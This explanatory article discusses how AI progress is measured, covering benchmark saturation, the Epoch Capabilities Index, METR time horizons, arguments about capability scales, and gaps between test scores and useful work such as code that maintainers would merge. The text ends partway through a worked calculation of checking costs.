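# Measuring AI Progress by Real-World Usefulness Instead of Benchmark Scores

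## What benchmark scores report and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text and respond with text, computer code or actions on a computer. A company that releases a new model usually publishes a table comparing its scores with those of rival models, and investors, journalists and governments use these tables to judge progress. A score can show that one model did better than another on a given test, but not how much more useful it is. Similarly, a series of scores over several years does not show how fast usefulness is growing. Economists and AI researchers have therefore proposed measuring progress in other units, including prices, hours saved and finished pieces of work.

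### How a score comes about

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a typical case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 338 original problems by expert mathematicians, of which the 43 hardest make up Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch publishes two of the Tier 4 problems and keeps the other 41 private, because a model that had seen the answers in its training data could repeat them. The model may reason at length and run code before it submits an answer, which is often a single whole number. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, and good reasoning earns no credit if the answer is wrong or missing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6%, or about 40 of the 41 private problems.

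Every score also depends on the conditions of the test. Epoch stops a FrontierMath attempt at one million tokens (a token is roughly a word fragment). Other conditions matter more, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, each correct for its own set-up. For the lower score, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. For the higher one, the software around the model also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

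### How a model reaches its users, and at what price

A model's posted price is its public list price per million tokens, before discounts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. A lawyer who feeds in 30,000 tokens of notes and old agreements and gets 10,000 tokens back would pay 80 cents.

Many users never see the posted price per token. Some pay a monthly subscription for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, and use the model within an allowance. Software developers pay by the token, through OpenAI's own programming interface or the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. Some of them build products to sell, so a lawyer may use the model inside a legal drafting tool without knowing which model it is. Large customers can also negotiate prices, which is one reason Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) left token prices out of their data in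 *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note on public indicators of AI's progress. They add that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task, so comparing posted prices can be misleading.

### Three quantities under one word

People use the word "progress" for at least three things. Capability is what a model can do under given test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Usefulness is the benefit people or firms get from using a model, minus the work of prompting it and checking and correcting its output. The effect on the economy is how building and using AI changes total output, productivity, prices and jobs.

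Suppose a lawyer uses a model to draft supply contracts, and a new version can handle the cross-border tax clauses the old one got wrong. The new version is more capable, but her work takes as long as before because all her contracts are domestic and she still reads every line, since she is responsible for the result.

Suppose instead that the model stays the same, but her firm connects it to its own templates and she learns which instructions produce a decent first draft. Checking the draft now takes her 20 minutes instead of 90. The model is more useful to her, although its capabilities haven't changed. But the gain may not show up in the economy. If the other side still takes three weeks to negotiate, the firm signs no more contracts than before. Soto and colleagues make the general point that a 10% improvement on one task need not bring a firm a proportional gain when the bottleneck lies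 elsewhere.

The total economic effect can also change while the model and its value to this lawyer stay the same. For example, it grows if a thousand other firms start using the model in the same way. Output can even rise before anyone uses the model for work. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that spending on data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers demand for buildings and equipment and excludes any productivity gain from using AI.

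Claims about new models often conflate these quantities. OpenAI's announcement quotes an executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, who calls Astra "a significant quality improvement" on complex legal tasks. That may well be true, but it is a customer's remark from early testing, published on the seller's page, and it includes no figures for hours or money.

### Full benchmarks and faint statistics

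When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The 99.9% score came about five months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the set-ups differed and the foundation loosened the scoring rule after launch (ARC Prize, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). Even the lower score of 62.7% would be a huge rise in that time.

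FrontierMath scores also approached the maximum. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a Tier 4 record of 38%, for a model a few versions before Astra. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0% on a version of the test that Epoch repaired in June 2026. Part of the increase may come from those repairs, which corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together, and so near the apparent ceiling, that the differences between them could be noise. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the error expected from a test of that size. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so it is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the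 error and near 0 when the gap is large. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which they class as high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. Saturation did not differ detectably between benchmarks with public and private test questions, but only four of the 60 kept their questions private.

The count of 29 is sensitive to how the index handles test size. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which inflates the expected error. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a 400-question test, the index is 0.95, but it would be 0.38 with all 400 questions counted. When Akhtar and colleagues tried both settings, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band of saturation. The index also takes the best score so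 far as the ceiling, so a high value can mean that models have mastered the task or that they are all stuck at the same mediocre level. Mastery is good news if the test was sound, but in either case the benchmark can no longer be used to tell which of the leading models is better.

A benchmark that still separates models leaves another problem, because the size of the gap depends on the test. OpenAI's own table compares Astra with Sol on dozens of them, including these:

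| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | professional work | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| BrowseComp | finding information on the web | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | composite of several tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

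Astra's advantage ranges from 0.3 to 23 points, depending on the test. Scores on some of the tests closest to paid work are still far below the maximum. In OpenAI's simulations of the OSWorld tasks, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, and many users would care more about that than about the seven-point difference in score.

The economic record for the same period shows much less change. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. That is faster than the 1.5% a year of the 2010s, but Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), notes that the faster pace dates from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026)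 judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far, and Furman calls the signs of an effect "debatable and not large".

Even that is disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic case that the gains started to arrive in 2025. By contrast, CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of output per unit of labour and capital combined that strips out the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

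Benchmark scores near their maximum and productivity statistics that show little effect can both be accurate. Soto and colleagues write that when a technology has many uses, its capabilities usually improve and its costs fall first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only later does productivity change. A benchmark score measures the start of this sequence and a productivity statistic measures the end, so neither measures usefulness, which comes in between.

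### Who needs a better unit

A law firm choosing between two models wants to know the cost of a finished contract that a lawyer has checked. Benchmark scores can show that a model is able to draft the contract. But as Soto and colleagues point out, whether it pays to use the model also depends on the cost of each use and the cost of fitting the model into the firm's systems, which outsiders can hardly observe.

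Statistical agencies have to decide how much of a price change reflects a change in quality, which is hard with chatbots because they improve quickly and many people use them for free. RAND, a US research institute, warns that GDP largely leaves out what free digital services contribute to consumers' welfare, and that statistics that don't account for quality improvements can overstate inflation and so understate growth in real output.

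Forecasters want to use benchmark scores to predict real-world effects. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI hopes that a point on its combined capability index might one day translate into an amount of revenue. The same piece mentions polling in which people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, so a forecast that assumes AI does a job because it can do the task would greatly overestimate actual use.

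Usefulness can be the wrong measure for judging risk. OpenAI tested Astra with its production safeguards off, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. At launch, the version on sale refused to write even a demonstration attack. Customers get no benefit from that skill, but regulators need to know about it because safeguards can fail. Regulators also need measures that last, and Akhtar and colleagues name the EU's AI Act among the rules that rely on benchmarks. The OECD says even AI researchers are unsure how benchmark results relate to what a system can do in real situations.

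### Four questions for any unit

Anyone proposing a replacement for benchmark scores has to work out what the new unit measures, whether its steps are equal, whose benefit it includes and how it can mislead people.

The FrontierMath score counts correct final answers. Each Tier 4 problem adds about 2.4 percentage points, so a model needs about four more correct answers to go from 10% to 20%. It needs the same number to go from 88% to 98%, though those last four problems may be far harder. The score doesn't reflect how useful the answers are, because each problem has the same weight regardless of how many people want the answer.

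*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, has since introduced a harder test built from 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Astra scored 3% on it, so the 97.6% does not mean that AI has nearly finished with research mathematics. To score 3%, the model settled about two questions that no one had answered before, working alone on a budget of $300 a problem. A reader who saw only the percentage might wrongly conclude that it is hopeless at mathematics.

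## Whether capability can be measured in equal steps

Benchmark scores rank models, but most claims about AI progress go further, for instance that one release was a bigger jump than another, that progress has sped up, or that a model is twice as good as the last one. These claims require a scale that measures how much better one model is than another, and it is doubtful that any scale of AI capability does this.

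### What each kind of scale permits

An ordinal scale can show which of two models is better, but not which of two improvements is larger. Suppose models A, B and C score 10, 20 and 40 on a test. If only the order of the scores matters, 10, 35 and 40 would give the same information, since A is still the worst and C the best. But the bigger jump is from B to C in the original scores and from A to B in the altered ones.

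On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing being measured. Celsius is an interval scale. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30, and the two increases are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. The claim that AI progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, because it means that capability grows by a larger amount each year.

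A temperature of 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20°C is 3.5% hotter than 10°C. Kelvin is a ratio scale, meaning it has equal steps and a true zero. "Twice as good" and "growing exponentially" are meaningful only on a ratio scale.

### Raw scores and Elo ratings

A raw score is a ratio scale of correct answers, since 20 right answers are twice as many as 10, but problems arise when people read it as a scale of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. Nobody would conclude that the higher scorer is 50% better at maths. If we instead compare their odds of answering correctly (3 to 2 against 2 to 3), the same answers make the higher scorer 2.25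 times as good.

The value of an extra point also depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 95% of the time is about as useless as one that gives them 80% of the time, but a system that made scientific breakthroughs in 5% of its attempts would already be extraordinarily useful.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, come closer to a real unit. They turn the gap between two ratings into an expected result, with a draw counting as half a win:

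P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, so Elo points form an interval scale of winning odds. Converting each rating R into a strength, 10^(R/400), gives a ratio scale (the Bradley–Terry model), on which double the strength means double the odds against any opponent. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so re-anchoring it can change a model's rating even when the model stays the same. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the Elo ratings on two of its tests in September 2026.

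Being good at a game more or less means having good odds of winning, but most work is different. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice nearly every time, giving her an enormous lead in a rating based on who wins jobs. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random, so their ratings will be close, even though Alice is still 10% more productive. Similarly, when users vote for the better of two AI answers, the gap between the two models' ratings depends partly on how closely the voters read.

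### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark question can take the place of the opponent. A model that answers half the questions has odds of 1 to 1 against the test, and one that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so it has half the strength. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers, rests on much the same mathematics. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied it to around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and Epoch AI maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is:

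score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

On a benchmark with α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score σ(0), or 50%. A model one unit below the difficulty should score σ(−1), or 27%, and a model two units above it should score σ(2), or 88%. So a model that scores 88% is three units more capable than one that scores 27%.

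The same arithmetic can compare models that never took the same test, because it puts different benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, and a newer model scores 88% on it and 27% on a new benchmark, all with α = 1. The newer model is two units above the old benchmark and one unit below the new one, so the new benchmark is three units harder than the old one, and the old model would score about 5% on it. The old benchmark is an anchor benchmark because both models took it. In practice, Epoch's software estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

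Those estimates do not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 is therefore not 15% more than an ECI of 130 in any useful sense.

The slope matters because benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same gain of 60 percentage points can therefore represent very different amounts of progress on the index.

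The choice of σ, however, determines the spacing. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% takes 1.9 units, almost as much as the 2 units from 50% to 88%. If scores instead rose in a straight line until they hit 100%, going from 88% to 98% would take about a quarter of the step from 50% to 88%. The data hardly help to choose between these curves. Ho and colleagues tried both, and by Lewis's account the fits were almost identical, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line.

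The choice matters most near the ends of the curve, because a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Epoch therefore counts any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which puts the model 6.9 units above the benchmark when α = 1. A cut-off of 99% would put it 4.6 units above. The index switched to a Bayesian model in 2026. Barry (2026) recommends the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* because the new uncertainty estimates are better justified. Tim H (2026) has since objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version depends on the cut-off.

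*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the record as of November 2026 is 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra led with 166. A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 when the index used only maths benchmarks. On software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, which it beat overall.

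### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that sounds much more concrete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

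P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is the ECI formula with log t, the logarithm of human task time, in place of difficulty and log h, the logarithm of the horizon, in place of capability. β is a slope like α, but it varies by model rather than by benchmark. The big difference is that METR uses the time people take on the tasks as the measure of difficulty, so it doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' scores.

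The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. In the form METR (2026) uses, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). A model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and should succeed at a third of 16-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds about half the time. Time has a true zero, so a horizon of 8 hours is twice a horizon of 4. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

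The horizon values are rough. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A larger set of 228 tasks narrowed such intervals, but METR (2026) noted in January that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. METR relies on estimates for most of the rest. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that task set.

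On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in its title that the relevant capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) summarises the main figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year.

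### Why steady gains look exponential

Lewis plotted METR's horizons against the plain percentage of tasks that each model solved, and found that the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points. This happens because the set contains about as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, or between four and eight, so each doubling of length covers about the same share of the tasks. A gain of six points therefore adds one hour to a one-hour horizon and 16 hours to a 16-hour horizon. If scores rise by the same amount each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

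The exponential trend is still an empirical finding, as Lewis accepts. Human task times range from seconds to days, and METR could have found that models stopped improving at some task length. But Lewis objects to reading hours as amounts of capability. He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with how far the task lies beyond their ability, so each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions are consistent with this. METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks from METR's codebase, so an eight-hour task for a contractor may take a staff member less than an hour. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of capability, and its growth has been closer to a straight line.

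The choice changes the story completely, as a comparison of four models shows:

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 h 53 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about a working week |

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to a horizon of less than five, so measured in hours it was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. On the ECI, it was a gain of five points. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, in the first two rows, have the same ECI score, but the horizon of Opus 4.5 is twice as long. That difference may be noise, since the intervals are wide, or Opus 4.5 may have been better at software than at the other things the ECI covers.

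The spacing looks just as odd over a longer period. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which conflicts with many users' impressions. Lewis puts the same ratio at about 30 when the gaps are measured in hours of time horizon. Nobody has an independent way to tell whether the ratio is 2, 30 or below 1.

### The argument against any good scale

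Lewis's general argument assumes that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale of capability itself, not just of something related to it.

He then separates two inferences. The first goes from a test result to the trait the test targets, such as skill at answering maths questions. The second goes from that trait to what people actually care about, such as being good at mathematics. Even if these connections are loose, a higher score still makes it likelier that a model is better. But the size of the gap between two scores shows how much better one model is only if both connections are almost as strict as a law of nature. They are that strict in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. A football scout can also time a player's sprint precisely, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer.

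The next premise is that the spacing between ECI scores comes from the assumed curve. Lewis considers two ways around this and finds that neither works. The first is to use only benchmarks that have the same slope. This would give a true interval scale, as with Elo ratings, but it would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and inferring real ability from those odds would be as uncertain as before. The second is to drop the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve. The method then works with almost any data, but it can only rank the models.

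Designers build benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and they abandon a benchmark once all the leading models do well on it. The tests therefore change along with the models they measure. If progress slowed down while new benchmarks separated models more and more finely, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The ECI's formula can distinguish these two trends only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve. School testing has a similar problem when it combines tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children's progress appears to speed up or slow down as they grow older.

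Lewis concludes that there is no good scale for general AI capability, and that people should argue about specific outcomes instead. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary.

The argument is strong against precise claims such as "twice as capable" but weaker against rough ones. Lewis grants that people can sometimes rank gaps by size without a scale. For example, the United States and North Korea clearly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. He also grants that replacing the logistic curve with another plausible one would not change the broad shape of the ECI trend. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, but this is only partly reassuring, because rank is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. If a company split one big improvement into 100 small releases, the top of the ranking would rise by 100 places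 instead of one.

Temperature measurement once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so early thermometers gave slightly different readings, and settling on a scale took a long exchange between theory and measurement. The discrepancy between the ECI and the time horizon is larger, because progress looks linear on the first and exponential on the second.

### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

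Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch treats the two findings as consistent and links them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It calculates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first one came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

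Lewis offers another explanation, that the tests cause the bend in both measures. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test maths, coding and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. When he ran Epoch's code, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The index may therefore have shifted towards the strengths of the newest models.

METR uses the same tasks for old and new models, so its trend can't bend for quite the same reason. But in the task set that Lewis analysed, roughly the easiest quarter of tasks are single small software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Long projects separate models more sharply, because every step has to succeed. If a model improves from 95% to 97% on single steps, its chance of completing a project of 20 such steps rises from 36% to 54%. Scores would therefore have risen faster as the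 leading models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, even if the models were improving at a constant rate. The bend in METR's trend does come at about that point.

Several other results fit this account. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration in 2024. An index of maths benchmarks alone seems to bend less than the full ECI. In METR's curve fitting, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it had failed reduces its 50% horizon by about a quarter, even though better results should not lower it. The likely reason is that METR fits one curve to two kinds of task that need different ones.

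None of this proves that the acceleration was an artefact, and Lewis says his analysis is far from conclusive. The ECI formula has a parameter for slope, so it may have handled the steeper slopes correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data are too good for them. WeirdML is his best evidence, but one noisy test can miss a real change. A more direct check would be to recalculate the index with a fixed set of benchmarks that have scores for models from both before and after 2024. Lewis didn't refit the index on subsets of benchmarks because he expected the thinner data to hide any bend, real or not.

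Epoch's explanation also doesn't fully fit the timing. The estimated date of the ECI's acceleration is five months before the first reasoning model came out, though such dates are imprecise. For now, the agreement between the two measures is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because both trends could have steepened for the same reason.

However, the artefact could explain only the bend. The leading models passed METR's seam in 2024, and their horizons have kept doubling every few months since. If Lewis is right, the older trend may have been too flat.

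### What Epoch and METR claim for their trends

Neither organisation presents its number as a direct measure of capability. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that ECI values are meaningless on their own, but that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope means faster or slower progress. Lewis rejects this claim. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. At the index's launch, for example, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. In a discussion of the launch, Epoch acknowledged that the index has no human baseline and that METR's unit is easier to interpret but narrower.

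Epoch argues that models reach top scores on individual benchmarks too quickly for those benchmarks to show long-run trends, and that the combined index produces a plausible ranking at almost no cost. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration, such as one from AI systems that improve themselves. In simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulation can't settle Lewis's objection, though, because it doesn't show what happens when real benchmark designers change their tests at the same moment.

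According to METR, an exponential curve fitted its horizons from 2019 to early 2025 far better than a straight line. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the absolute horizons were very different. The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizon itself. If METR's contractors were all three times slower than a typical expert, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

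Forecasts about tasks avoid much of the dispute over spacing. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. By November the horizon was about a working week, so both the trend and her central forecast were too low. Judging the forecast doesn't require deciding how much more capable the models had become, because it concerned which tasks they could finish.

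METR's choice of tasks matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks added to the November update that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

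## Why higher scores need not mean more useful work

Even on a scale with equal steps, a model's score could rise without the model helping anyone get more work done. Sometimes the score is too high. In other cases the score is correct, but the model's output needs a colleague's approval, an hour of checking, or something else before the job is finished. If firms only need time to adapt, the benefits will come later, but if the score was inflated, they may never come.

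### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Most benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to grade. The model receives everything it needs and produces one output, which is then graded. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said in a podcast about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, that a high score is evidence that AI can do self-contained pieces of digital work, but not that it can do the jobs those pieces come from. His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have predicted that an AI able to answer half of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, another benchmark, would change the economy far more than it did.

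Researchers have measured this gap most directly in software. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. A benchmark usually replaces the maintainer with automatic tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed such tests in 38% of its attempts at fairly large tasks. When METR reviewed a subset of the model's pull requests by hand, none was good enough to merge without changes.

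METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the merge rates so that 68% counts as 100%, and a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets 50%. Even with this adjustment in the models' favor, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

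Some of the rejected patches were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the issue. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the benchmark score rose, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more patches, because many that would have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on code quality.

The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer commented on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. The newest model in the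 study is from 2025.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. METR looked for such cases and found one among 27 issues.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. One task asks for a helper function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed because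 the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where the helper sends its text.

The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) are larger, and the grading puts more weight on requirements that the user never states. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared, but by very different amounts:

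| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 seemed almost as good as Astra on the older version, but its score on the new one is little more than half of Astra's. Unstated requirements may explain only part of this difference, since the reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code. The score also isn't the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. A solution that avoids every disqualifying fault still loses points for style, so the share that passes is higher than the score. Cognition also uses a language model rather than a maintainer to grade code quality.

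### Small error rates over many steps

If a model gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, and every step has to be right, it finishes the job without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A benchmark that tested single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how far consistency lags behind average accuracy. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

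These easy questions are not a random sample, because each family grew out of a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that only needs the model to read text would see fewer errors than the headline figure suggests.

That unevenness matters for the compounding calculation too, because 0.99^100 assumes that errors occur at random. Across 100 jobs of 100 steps each, a 1% error rate means 100 errors. If they all fell in the same job, the other 99 would succeed. Models can also notice and fix their own mistakes. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it would complete about 90% of 100-step jobs. A score on single steps therefore predicts little about performance on long jobs unless the test also records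 whether errors cluster and whether the model recovers from them.

### The cost of checking

A benchmark's grader works for free, at least as far as the score is concerned. In an office, somebody has to spend time finding out whether the output is right. Suppose an accountant needs 60 minutes to write a report by hand and 15 minutes to check one written by a model, and has to redo every failure from scratch. If the model succeeds with probability p, and its own running time is negligible, the expected time in minutes is:

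15 + 60 × (1 − p)

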